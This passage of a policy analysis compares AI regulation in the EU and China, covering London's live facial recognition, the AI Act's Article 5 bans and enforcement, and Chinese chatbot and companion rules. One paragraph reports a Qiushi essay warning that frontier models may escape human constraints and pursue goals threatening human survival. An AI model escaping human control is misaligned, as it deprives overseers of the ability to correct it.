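The last row shows results from police use on the street. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 10 false alerts among more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025. Officers did not stop four of these ten people, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. Nobody knows how many wanted people the cameras missed. Still, critics who say that most alerts are false are relying on older systems or looser settings.

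A low false-alarm rate does not help if hardly anyone on the watchlist walks past. London's railway police spent £320,000 on a trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition, according to *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026).

### Who bears the remaining errors?

The best-known evidence of unequal error is a 2019 study of 189 algorithms by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). When comparing two photographs, many algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. Some algorithms that search a whole database showed no such difference. Accuracy has since improved greatly. NEC, which supplies London's police, reported an error rate of 0.07 per cent in a 2025 NIST test of searches among 12 million people. Such tests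 use still photographs, which are easier to match than faces in a moving crowd.

The gap has shrunk in the best systems, but police also use less accurate ones. In late 2025 the British government published a test of the algorithm that police forces used to search their national database of custody photographs. At one setting, it returned false matches in 0.04 per cent of searches for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. For Black women the figure was 9.9 per cent. The clearest recent evidence of unequal error therefore comes from searches of recorded images, which Article 5 does not ban.

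The live figures from London are too small to settle the matter, but they are not reassuring. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people, an imbalance the police call statistically insignificant. That depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. If it was 40 per cent, which is high even for London, chance alone would produce eight or more such alerts out of ten only about once in 80 times. The watchlist might explain part of the imbalance, because people are more likely to resemble someone on it if it contains many people of their ethnicity. The software would not be at fault for that, but the practice of using it this way would still be open to objection.

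Even correct alerts can fall unequally across groups, because the police choose both the watchlist and the districts where the cameras are used, and better software cannot correct this. South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition* found that the cameras still flagged Black Londoners disproportionately in 2025.

Unequal error is a real problem but a poor basis for a permanent ban, because the argument weakens as the technology improves. The argument that surveillance deters protest grows stronger, because nervous protesters have more reason to stay away when cameras are better at recognising them.

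### What safeguards can repair

London's experience is evidence against the claim that live systems leave no time for corrections. Officers checked the alerts, ended the mistaken stops quickly and, by the force's own account, arrested nobody because of a false alert that year. A second check by a trained person can undo most of the harm from errors if officers take it seriously.

Deterrence is harder to fix, since safeguards help only if people believe in them. The London police immediately delete the biometric data of passers-by who are not on the watchlist, but someone in the crowd has to trust that they do. In Karpa's experiment, assuring participants that encryption protected their answers made no detectable difference. If Xu is right that people mainly react to what they expect others to do, reassuring them one at a time is not enough.

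The best argument for a ban may be one the recitals omit: permitted uses tend to expand, and a ban forces a government to defend each expansion in the legislature. London's police first tried live facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016 and have used it operationally since 2020. By 2025 they were scanning more than 3.5 million faces a year. They then tested cameras mounted on street furniture in the borough of Croydon and plan to bring them to the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). In May 2026 Big Brother Watch (2026), a British civil liberties group, objected to plans to use the technology at protests. Each step was modest compared with the one before, and Parliament has not passed a law dedicated to the technology.

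Russia went much further, using facial recognition to help find dissenters and men for the military draft. But a Russian ban would hardly have prevented this without independent courts to enforce it, and courts that can enforce a ban can also enforce strict conditions. The advantage of a ban is therefore practical, because it is easier to see that a system is switched on than to judge whether each search was necessary. The AI Act gains only part of this advantage, because its exceptions mean that a running system may be lawful.

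### What London's police have gained

The Metropolitan Police's main evidence for live facial recognition is the number of arrests it has led to. There were 962 between September 2024 and September 2025, more than a quarter of them linked to violence against women and girls. Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge* reports that 549 of those arrested were wanted by the courts and 347 by the force. In 2026 the force won a court case over its use of the technology, and its *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports more than 2,100 arrests in total. In the six-month Croydon pilot, 470,000 people passed the cameras and the police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people.

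Some of these arrests may well have prevented serious harm. The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) describes how the cameras identified a convicted paedophile, now back in prison, who was walking hand in hand with an eight-year-old girl.

The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2025) questions how typical such cases are and disputes that the cameras mainly find serious wanted criminals. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, London Assembly member Garbett (2026) argues that it is "impossible to prove" that the technology does more for public safety than other policing would, because the police have not published the figures needed.

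This objection is sound. An arrest shows that the camera found someone. It doesn't show that officers would have failed to find the same person at home a week later, or that the officers beside the van would have achieved less doing other work. The police have also said the technology contributed to London's falling murder rate, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. But many other things affect murder, and the force deliberately sends the cameras to places with more crime, so a simple comparison between districts would mislead. The force could learn much more by randomly choosing which of a set of similar districts get cameras, then comparing crime in those with and without them.

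### From the first draft to the compromise

The European Commission did not originally plan an AI law. In 2018 it appointed an expert group to write ethics guidelines, as Smuha (2025) recounts in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*. It later decided to legislate because the group pointed out gaps in existing law, civil society organisations demanded binding duties and some companies wanted legal certainty. The Commission published a policy paper in February 2020 and a draft law in April 2021.

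The draft banned four practices: two kinds of manipulation, social scoring, and live identification by police. The scoring ban applied only to public authorities that rated people's "trustworthiness", a word many readers took as a reference to China. The ban on live identification already had exceptions for victims, threats and suspects.

| Stage | Social scoring | Live remote biometric identification |
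|---|---|---|
| Commission's draft, April 2021 | Banned for public authorities and those acting for them | Banned for police, with exceptions; suspects of 32 kinds of offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years |
| Member states' position, December 2022 | Ban extended to private companies | Ban kept for police, with wider exceptions |
| Parliament's position, June 2023 | Banned for everyone | Banned in public places for everyone, without exceptions |
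| Compromise, December 2023 | Banned for everyone, if the treatment is out of context, unjustified or disproportionate | Banned for police, with exceptions; suspects of 16 kinds of offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years |

EU governments and the Parliament agreed that the ban on social scoring should cover companies, and the word "trustworthiness" was removed from the text. These changes shifted the ban's focus from an imagined Chinese system to the welfare offices and lenders that score people in Europe.

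The negotiators disagreed about live identification to the end. In June 2021, the EU's data protection authorities had called for a general ban on recognising people in public places. The Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, after rejecting an attempt by the centre-right European People's Party to restore exceptions. Amnesty International's *Civil society AI Act trilogues statement* (July 2023) warned the negotiators that AI poses even greater risks in policing, security and migration control. Most governments wanted to keep live identification available for use against serious crime and terrorism, and insisted on leaving national security out of the law.

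In the compromise, the Parliament gave up its complete ban. In return it got the shorter list of offences, stricter conditions for each search, and several bans the Commission had not proposed, including those on face scraping and on emotion recognition at work and in schools. It did not get the ban it wanted on emotion recognition by police and border guards. The final line between banned and permitted uses therefore reflects bargaining as well as the reasons in the recitals.

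### "The exceptions legalise what the law claims to ban"

Liberties expects the prohibitions to become "empty declarations" because their exceptions are so broad, and believes that the exceptions for live facial recognition undermine the purpose of the ban. There is a good case for this view. Before the AI Act, a government that wanted live facial recognition had to come up with its own justification and defend it under data protection law. Now it can copy a list of purposes and a procedure that the EU has already approved. To search for one kidnapped child, the police need cameras, software and trained staff, all of which remain after the search ends. People in the street cannot tell when the system is searching, so if the possibility of identification deters them, a camera that is usually off may deter them almost as much as one that is always on.

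The criticism overstates the Act's legal effect. The Act does not provide a legal basis for processing personal data, and its exceptions apply only in member states that pass their own laws allowing them. It also prevents governments from relying on the looser general grounds in the data protection rules for police. Early experience has been mixed. Czech police switched off their system at Prague airport, while police in Frankfurt introduced one that follows the exceptions. The criticism is more persuasive as a political prediction, because governments that build these networks will want to use them, and adding an offence to an existing list is easier than creating the list.

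### "The ban costs lives"

Mark Rowley, the head of London's police, says that policing will fail if it cannot "keep pace with criminals through technology" (Digital Journal, *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones*, 2026). Applied to the European ban, the argument is that the exceptions help mainly when the police already know about a particular victim, attack or serious suspect. Many killings begin less dramatically, for example with a man harassing his former partner and ignoring a court order to stay away. Harassment is not among the offences for which the AI Act allows a live search, and by the time he has committed one that is, it may be too late. Lawmakers can easily overlook the people who would have lived if the police had found such a man earlier, because no statistic counts them.

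Several of the London police's own examples would have been illegal in the EU. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2025, the police used the cameras to find a man wanted by the courts for almost ten years for harassing a woman. In Lewisham, they found a registered sex offender who was hiding his internet history in breach of a court order, and he received a 20-month sentence. The police were only checking whether he obeyed the order, not looking for him over a new crime. The European exceptions do cover searches for rape suspects.

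Banning live facial recognition therefore means giving up some arrests, but no one has shown that it leads to deaths. That would require evidence that the technology prevents deaths that ordinary policing would not, and arrest totals cannot provide it. Defenders of the ban also lack good evidence. False alerts in London are now so rare that they alone cannot justify giving up these arrests. The remaining arguments are that surveillance deters lawful activity and that it gradually expands, and nobody has measured either effect well in a European democracy.

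The example of the violent former partner supports a narrower change than the one the police want. The EU could amend the Act to add stalking and breaches of protection orders to its list of offences. Police could then ask a court for permission to search for one dangerous man, but they still could not scan a shopping street for everyone with an outstanding warrant. Police in London make most of their facial recognition arrests that way.

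## How the Chinese state regulates AI and governs with it

Chinese regulators have written detailed rules for companies that offer AI to the public, but they place few limits on officials. The State Council wants ministries, police and cities to use much more AI.

### Six sets of rules

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) traces China's AI rules from recommendation algorithms to chatbots. The table also includes the labelling rules and the amended Cybersecurity Law.

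| Rules on | In force since | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 1 March 2022 | Companies register influential algorithms and let users switch off personalised recommendations |
| Deep synthesis, meaning synthetic text, images, voices and video | 10 January 2023 | Companies label synthetic content and verify users' identities |
| Generative AI | 15 August 2023 | Companies answer for their training data and output, and handle complaints |
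| Labelling of AI content | 1 September 2025 | AI content carries a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata |
| Cybersecurity, as amended | 1 January 2026 | The state supports AI research and monitors its risks; maximum fines rise |
| Human-like chatbots | 15 July 2026 | Companies prevent emotional dependence and protect children |

Several of these rules protect consumers in ways a European would recognise. According to the law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), the 2022 rules bar companies from using a customer's preferences and buying habits to set unreasonably different prices. A travel app, for example, may not charge a regular customer more for a hotel room because her history suggests she will pay. Under the deep synthesis rules, companies must tell users that they need separate consent from anyone whose face or voice they edit. China had this consent rule for deepfakes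 almost four years before the EU banned sexual deepfakes, although the rule relies on users to ask for consent.

The labelling rules also require social media platforms to label AI-generated pictures. If an uploaded picture's metadata identify it as AI-generated, the platform must tell viewers. If the metadata are missing but the user declares the picture to be synthetic, the platform must label it as possibly AI-generated. If only the platform's own software finds traces of AI, it must label the picture as suspected of being AI-generated. A screenshot removes the metadata, so the system depends heavily on detection by the platforms' software.

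### What a company must do to launch a chatbot

China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempt companies, research institutes and other organisations that do not offer the technology to the public in China. A company whose language model is used only by its own staff is therefore exempt. Public services that can influence opinion or mobilise people, which in practice include ordinary chatbots, need a security assessment and a filing with the CAC.

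The company first tests itself against a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). The standard is formally voluntary, but according to its introduction, as translated by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, it supports the filing procedure. A company that ignored it would have little chance of approval.

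The tests begin with the training data. According to the consulting firm Tech Jacks Solutions, staff check 4,000 sampled items by hand and software scans a tenth of the data. More than 98 per cent of that tenth must be acceptable. The AI developer also compiles a list of forbidden keywords, which it updates weekly, and at least 2,000 test questions on 31 kinds of risk, ranging from inciting subversion to discrimination and violations of privacy.

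The company then puts 1,000 of the questions to the chatbot, and at least 900 answers must be acceptable. It also asks 300 questions that the chatbot should refuse, and the chatbot must refuse at least 285 of them. In a third test, the chatbot may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a set of questions it ought to answer, some of them about China's political system and history. The company therefore can't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether, and has to train the chatbot to give answers the authorities accept.

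Next, the company sends its self-assessment, keyword list and test questions to the CAC's provincial office. That office reviews the filing first, followed by the national CAC. Tech Jacks Solutions estimates that the review takes three to six months. A company that builds its chatbot on another firm's approved model needs only a provincial registration, which takes two to three months. The CAC regularly publishes the names of approved services.

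Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* contrasts two views. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers' observation that many companies now merely register their assessments, while Sheehan says regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe. ChinaTalk explains that there are two procedures. The older registration of algorithms is largely a formality, but the authorities test large models themselves, several times. Sheehan's description is more accurate for a company with a new chatbot, because the company cannot lawfully launch it without an approval that the CAC can delay indefinitely.

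### Chatbots that act as friends

A further set of rules applies if the company's chatbot acts as a friend or partner. Five agencies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July, according to Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. They cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating in order to maintain an emotional relationship with the user. Customer service bots, work assistants and educational tools are exempt.

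These rules would help the lonely man with the clinging chatbot, who would struggle to prove significant harm under Article 5 of the AI Act. They directly prohibit services from fostering emotional dependence that damages users' real relationships, and from keeping users in a conversation they want to leave. If he shows signs of dependence, the provider must remind him that he is talking to an AI, and tell him after every two hours of continuous use how long he has been online. If he seems suicidal, the provider must intervene and contact his guardian or emergency contact. The rules also bar children from having virtual partners or relatives.

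The provider must assess the service's safety before launch, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 active users a month. App stores must check that the provider has done so. The maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000). A large company would worry far more about the authorities' power to stop the service from accepting new users or order it to close.

The article that prohibits emotional manipulation also bans content that incites subversion, violates "socialist core values" or promotes "historical nihilism", the Party's term for versions of history it rejects. Providers can detect despair only by monitoring very private conversations. They need the user's consent to share these conversations with third parties unless the law provides otherwise, and Chinese security laws create fairly broad exceptions, so the rules protect users much better from the company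 than from the state.

The Chinese scholars Dong and Wang (2026) criticise the rules on more technical grounds in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*. They object that key definitions are imprecise and that the rules identify vulnerable users by a single criterion, and they want providers to consider a user's mental state as well. The special sections on children and the elderly would not cover a depressed 40-year-old man, whereas Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act at least lists disability and a person's social or economic situation.

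Regulators are not hostile to these products. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) quotes a CAC official as saying the rules should promote the industry's sound development. Eight months before the rules appeared, the government had listed companionship among the AI applications it wanted more of.

### The AI Plus plan

That list comes from *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, usually known as AI Plus, which the State Council released on 26 August 2025. The plan covers science, industry, consumption, welfare, governance and international cooperation. It aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. It is unclear whether these percentages refer to people, companies or devices, so officials will have some freedom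 to declare success.

The plan's chapter on governance describes how the state itself should use AI. Cities should modernise their infrastructure and make their operations more intelligent. Government offices should identify what citizens need, plan services in advance and process paperwork automatically. The plan also calls for AI to supervise public tenders, which could make bribery harder.

The same chapter calls for more AI in "public security early warning, and public security management" and in "maintaining and shaping national security". This language covers both flood warnings and warnings that people are planning a protest. Online, the chapter says, AI should identify information precisely, assess situations in advance and deal with risks in real time. It says officials should introduce AI in a safe and orderly way, but doesn't exclude any use, require a court's permission or give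 citizens a right to object. This is not surprising, because the State Council wrote it as a programme for spreading the technology. But no Chinese law has a list of AI uses forbidden to the state like the one in Article 5 of the EU AI Act.

### Hangzhou's City Brain

The best-known city platform, City Brain, predates the plan. Hangzhou and the technology company Alibaba announced it in October 2016 and first tested it on traffic in the district of Xiaoshan. The system combines footage from road cameras with vehicle positions to estimate how many cars are waiting at each junction, then adjusts the traffic lights. If a camera shows a collision, the system alerts the police. It can also turn the lights green along an ambulance's route.

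Alibaba reported that traffic in Xiaoshan moved 15 per cent faster and that ambulances arrived in half the time. It also pointed out that Hangzhou had dropped from the fifth most congested city in China to the 57th by 2018. Some improvement is plausible, because lights that respond to traffic waste less time than those on a fixed schedule.

But the figures come from Alibaba, which sells the system and also owns AutoNavi, whose navigation data underlie the best-known Chinese congestion rankings. Hangzhou's fall in the ranking is weak evidence that the system works, because the city had limited new car registrations since 2014 and was expanding its metro, and both measures reduce congestion without AI. A better test would have been to switch the system on at randomly chosen junctions and compare them with the rest.

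Officials can use a city's connected databases for much more than traffic. In February 2020 Hangzhou introduced a health code, developed with Alibaba's affiliate Ant, that rated people's risk of Covid-19 as green, yellow or red. *The New York Times* found that the software appeared to share data with the police. That May, the city's health commission proposed a permanent version that would score residents on their sleep, exercise, drinking and smoking. Chinese internet users objected strongly, and the city did not introduce it.

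The clearest case of abuse occurred in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province. In June 2022, customers of several rural banks that had frozen their savings planned to protest there. Their health codes turned red although they posed no risk of infection, so they could not travel or enter public buildings. An official investigation found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors. After a public outcry, the city's disciplinary authorities punished five officials. The system was effective at stopping a protest and did not need advanced AI to do so. If an AI system had assigned the codes, a European court would probably have regarded this as social scoring, because a bank dispute is unrelated to a person's right to board a train.

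### Software for judges and officials

Chinese courts use software to transcribe hearings, find similar cases and draft documents. In Shanghai, a program called the 206 System checks whether the police have collected the evidence that a criminal charge requires. Some courts also have software that warns a judge, and sometimes the judge's superiors, when a sentence differs greatly from those in comparable cases. In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court said that AI may assist judges but may not decide cases, and that judges remain responsible for their decisions.

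AI software in Chinese courts serves court leaders as well as the parties. It may prevent arbitrary sentences, but it also makes it harder for judges to depart from the usual outcome when they have good reason to. In their 2021 study *Automating Fairness?*, Stern, Liebman and colleagues found that the data were incomplete and many algorithms untested. They warn that automation could weaken judges' authority and create new blind spots for the state.

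The state has also tried using AI to detect corruption among its own officials. In 2019 the *South China Morning Post* reported on Zero Trust, a system that searched more than 150 government databases for warning signs, such as an official's relative receiving a contract. It had helped identify 8,721 officials since 2012. Only about 30 counties and cities had tried it, and several had switched it off, apparently because officials disliked it, though residents cannot switch off the facial recognition cameras in their towns.

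### The promised AI law and the warning in *Qiushi*

According to Caixin, NDRC official Wang Ruomeng promised on 3 November 2026 to speed up work on a comprehensive AI law. Wang also announced further legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important applications, along with safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI systems, Caixin reported. East Money reported that Wang said at the same event that several AI safety incidents had occurred around the world in 2026 and called for common safety standards.

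Officials had promised much the same twice before, so the statement matters less than it may seem. The justice minister said in March that the government would speed up its research on AI legislation, and an NDRC spokesperson said in July that it would accelerate the AI law. None of the three statements included a ban on particular government uses. Still, the emphasis on life-cycle standards suggests that Beijing is now more concerned about the models themselves, not only their output.

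On 16 November, the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay under the name Qing Yuan. The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It says that during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, they could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and even threaten human survival. It calls for safety red lines and permanent human control. The journal's website repeated the warning on 27 November.

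According to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*, Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication. Others may read it as the journal's own view, and it does not call for slower development. Two months earlier, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) had reported that Chinese policymakers were preparing for some of these risks.

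Europe and China could cooperate on this danger without agreeing about surveillance, since neither wants an AI model that nobody controls. The same essay explains why they are unlikely to agree about surveillance. It says American and European thinking starts from the rights of the individual, while developing countries seek to unite individual and public interests. It argues that countries therefore draw their ethical red lines in different places, and that each should be free to choose its own model of governance.

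### What China accepted at UNESCO

China accepted a limit on AI very close to the European bans in one document, the *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence*. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted it on 23 November 2021 as its first global text on AI ethics. Under paragraph 26, "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". This sentence is broader than Article 5 because it has no exceptions and applies whether or not a score leads to unfair treatment.

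China was among the 193 member states that agreed on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which asks them to apply its provisions "on a voluntary basis". Countries adopt UNESCO recommendations without signing them, although Neowin's *UNESCO member states sign document for the healthy development of AI* calls China a signatory. IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) noted at the time that some member states were known to use AI for mass surveillance. Gabriela Ramos, the UNESCO official responsible for the text, called both social scoring and mass surveillance invasive but named no country, according to SCMP's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*.

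How Beijing reconciles the UNESCO recommendation with its practice has to be inferred from its descriptions of its own systems. Officially, social credit is an institution of the market economy and the cameras protect public safety, so neither would count as the social scoring or mass surveillance that UNESCO rejects. This interpretation is easy to make because the recommendation's principles do not define either term. The recommendation also allows limits on human rights if they have a lawful basis and are reasonable, necessary and proportionate, and it requires respect for national sovereignty in the use of data.

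This defence is partly convincing for social credit, since most of the system rates companies and uses little AI. It fails for the police platform in Xinjiang, which collected data on practically everyone in the region, more than any serious test of necessity would allow. The sovereignty clause does not support the defence either, because it permits states to regulate data only in compliance with international law and with respect for privacy.

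The July 2026 plan for international AI cooperation from China's National Development and Reform Commission, which Yicai published in full, supports privacy, transparency and non-discrimination but does not mention social scoring or mass surveillance.

### A poetry chatbot and a hiring tool

Two ordinary products show how the EU and China differ in what they choose to control. In the EU, a company that offers a chatbot for writing poems must tell users that they are dealing with a machine, and it has further duties if it trained a general-purpose model itself. The chatbot needs no approval before launch in the EU, but in China it needs months of political and safety tests. The EU classes software that sorts job applications as high-risk because it can unfairly deny someone a job. A Chinese employer that uses such software internally must follow the general rules on personal data and automated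 decisions, but it does not have to file under the generative AI rules because the public can't use the software.

European law imposes its strictest duties where AI can harm an individual, while Chinese law imposes them where AI can influence many people at once. Chinese law also protects individuals, and its rules on companion chatbots protect children more thoroughly than Article 5 of the EU AI Act does.

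| | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Main trigger for strict duties | Risk to a person's health, safety or rights | Ability to influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Whom the AI rules bind | Companies and public bodies, outside national security | Mainly companies that serve the public |
| What is banned outright | Ten practices, several of them aimed at police or other authorities | Forbidden content and some company practices, such as virtual partners for children |
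| Who can stop an unlawful state system | Independent courts and data protection authorities | Higher officials, Party disciplinary bodies and courts under Party leadership |

The last row matters most to the people these systems are used on. A Dutch court ended SyRI by ruling that the law behind it violated human rights. Chinese citizens can also sue a government agency, and sometimes win, but the Party leads the courts, which cannot strike down a national law or regulation. The depositors in Zhengzhou got their green codes back because their case caused a scandal that embarrassed the government, and someone whose case attracts no attention can hardly rely on the same outcome. Disciplinary authorities punished the officials, but the system stayed in place.

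### Control, or an answer to complaints?

One group of scholars sees Chinese AI policy mainly as a means of control. Anu Bradford, in *Digital Empires* (2023), calls the Chinese model "state-driven", the European model rights-driven and the American model market-driven. The filing system is good evidence for this reading. It applies to services because they can shape opinion, and makes companies do the censors' work at their own expense. Beraja and colleagues' finding that police buy more facial recognition after unrest also supports this reading.

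Other scholars emphasise that the government responds to real problems. According to Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024), a 2020 magazine article drawing on the work of Chinese sociologists showed that delivery companies' algorithms set routes and times that exploited and endangered riders. The article caused a public outcry, and regulators responded with new provisions within a year. The 2022 rules require platforms to protect workers' pay and rest when algorithms assign their jobs.

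Economic aims also restrain the regulators. *Navigating China's Regulatory Approach to Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* finds a tension in the 2023 rules between containing risks and encouraging innovation. The draft required everything a chatbot generated to be true and accurate, which no company could have guaranteed. The final version, which ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* quotes, requires only "effective measures" to increase accuracy and reliability, a concession that suggests the government was not interested solely in control.

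Both readings are right about part of the evidence. The delivery riders' case shows the limits of the government's pragmatism, since it was willing to correct the algorithms but not to let the riders organise. In February 2021, while regulators were taking up the riders' complaints, Beijing police detained Chen Guojiang, a rider who had built a large network of colleagues and publicised their working conditions. They accused him of "picking quarrels and provoking trouble" and held him for almost a year.

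## How far the bans reach: exclusions, enforcement and exports

Unlike most Chinese AI rules, the AI Act binds ministries and police forces, except when they use AI exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes. The bans depend on national authorities to enforce them, and many member states were slow to appoint any. The bans hardly apply outside the EU.

### One camera system, several users

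Article 2(3) excludes national security, defence and military uses from the Act. According to the European Commission, the exclusion depends on what a system is for, not on who runs it. It can therefore cover a private company working for an intelligence service, but not software that an army lends to the police.

Suppose a company sells live facial recognition to a city's police and to the country's intelligence service, and both connect it to the cameras at the main station. The Commission calls this a dual-use system, so the company has to comply with the Act. Whether the police and the intelligence service must also comply depends on what they are looking for.

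| Who uses the cameras, and why | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| The police search for an armed robber | Yes: they need a national law and a court's permission |
| The intelligence service follows a suspected foreign spy | No |
| A security company follows the spy for the intelligence service | No |
| The police borrow the service's system to find a murderer | Yes, even if they use it only once |
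| The police try to prevent a terrorist attack | Yes, because this is law enforcement |
| The intelligence service tries to prevent the same attack | Probably not |

When the intelligence service uses the system for its own purposes, the Act does not require a court's permission, registration or an annual report. National law and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply.

If the service recognises a wanted man and tips off the police, the Act does not settle whether acting on the tip counts as using the system for law enforcement. If it does, the police need one of the exceptions in Article 5; otherwise, the service can run searches that the police may not run themselves.

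### Can a government escape a ban by relabelling its purpose?

Civil society groups opposed a blanket exclusion because they feared governments would present ordinary police work as national security. In January 2025, the journalists' network Investigate Europe used documents from closed negotiations to report that France had pushed especially hard for the exclusion.

It is reasonable to worry that governments will use the national security exclusion to avoid Article 5. The CJEU counts preventing terrorism as part of national security, which the Act excludes, but Article 5 treats it as a police task that requires independent permission. A government can therefore avoid needing permission by giving the task to its intelligence service.

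Defenders of the exclusion can reply that a government's claim of national security is not final. In a 2020 case brought by the campaign group Privacy International, the CJEU held that a state cannot set EU law aside merely by invoking national security. The term covers threats that could seriously destabilise a country, and the court has ruled that road safety is not among them. Shoplifting or a peaceful march like the one Hungary tried to ban would not qualify either. The Act also binds the EU's own police and border agencies, Europol and Frontex.

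However, the 2020 case concerned telecommunications companies that had to hand data to intelligence services. In another judgment the same day, the court said that EU privacy rules for telecommunications do not apply when a state intercepts communications itself, without imposing duties on companies. An intelligence service with its own cameras is closer to that situation. Governments therefore cannot easily relabel ordinary policing as national security, but they can move counterterrorism, and perhaps the monitoring of groups they consider extremist, outside Article 5. Courts can correct abuses only if someone brings a case, and people rarely learn that an intelligence service has identified them.

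The other exclusions are narrower. Companies may research and test a prohibited technique before they put a product on the market, but this exclusion doesn't cover tests on the public. In the Commission's example, a city testing facial recognition on volunteers at a street carnival must comply with the Act or use the Act's special rules for real-world tests. The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The Commission says criminal activity never counts as purely personal, so someone who commits a crime by making a fake nude at home might not be exempt.

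### What a breach can cost

The maximum fine for breaching Article 5 is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million.

For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is whichever amount is lower. A firm whose entire turnover of €2 million a year comes from an undressing app would pay at most €140,000, and it may pay nothing if it has no assets in the EU.

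Each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined and how heavily, so in some countries a police force that illegally scans a crowd may face no fine. An order to switch off the system would matter more, because a fine on the police only moves money between public bodies. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which enforces the Act against EU institutions, can fine them up to €1.5 million.

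The Commission concludes that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are high. Narrow interpretation is common where penalties are severe, but it does not fit well with the Commission's broad reading of terms such as "social behaviour". A company that contests a fine will probably quote the Commission's call for a narrow reading.

The Act's chapter on penalties took effect on 2 August 2025, six months after the first bans, so in principle authorities could impose fines from that day. But according to the European Commission, the rules on enforcing the bans applied only from 2 August 2026. For eighteen months the bans were binding without a working enforcement system, although someone affected by a breach could still go to a national court.

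### A complaint from a call centre

A call-centre employee in Munich who suspects that software is analysing her voice to detect anger can complain to the Bundesnetzagentur. The agency became Germany's central body for complaints under the AI Act on 29 July 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. Her union could also complain, because the Act allows anyone with grounds to suspect a breach to do so.

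The agency can then use the powers described in the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* to demand the provider's documentation, data sets and source code. If it finds a breach, it can impose a fine and order the employer to stop.

If the case affects other member states, the agency informs their authorities and the Commission. They have 30 days to object to its measures, compared with three months for most other breaches. If any of them objects, the Commission has 60 days to decide whether the practice is prohibited. This procedure is meant to prevent software that is illegal in Germany from being tolerated in Austria.

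Under the AI Act, the agency must take the employee's complaint into account, but she has no right to a decision. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority must look into her complaint and tell her the outcome, and she can sue the authority if it does nothing. She would therefore be wise to complain to both the agency and the data protection authority.

### Ten authorities, perhaps more

By 2 August 2025, each member state had to appoint a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that test and certify AI products. Most missed the deadline. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the appointments, found on 17 June 2026 that nine of the 27 had appointed both. Twelve had made proposals or appointed only one. The remaining six, Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece, had neither.

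Germany's law took effect six weeks later, so at least ten states had a market surveillance authority by the end of July. More may have one now, since Poland's lower house passed its law in June. The official figures are lower because they include only the contact points on the Commission's list. The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) counted eight in March, and the Commission marks three entries on its list as awaiting final adoption.

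A country that has formally appointed its authorities may still have gaps in enforcement. The Future of Life Institute counts Denmark among the nine because of a 2025 law. But B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reports that in August the Danish ministry was still choosing authorities for the new transparency rules, because a bill had lapsed when an election was called. Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, said that someone who discovered an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain. The two accounts may both be accurate if the 2025 law covers the bans but not the newer duties.

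Hungary's market surveillance authority is the Minister for Enterprise Development. The Act requires such authorities to be independent and impartial, but a minister can hardly be impartial about a facial recognition law that the minister's own government passed.

### Why there are no cases yet

By early December 2026 no authority had publicly announced an investigation, a decision or a fine under Article 5, and there was no known court ruling on whether a practice breached it. On 18 November the member states discussed their experience with the bans at the AI Board, which coordinates national authorities. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) mentions no cases in its account of the discussion.

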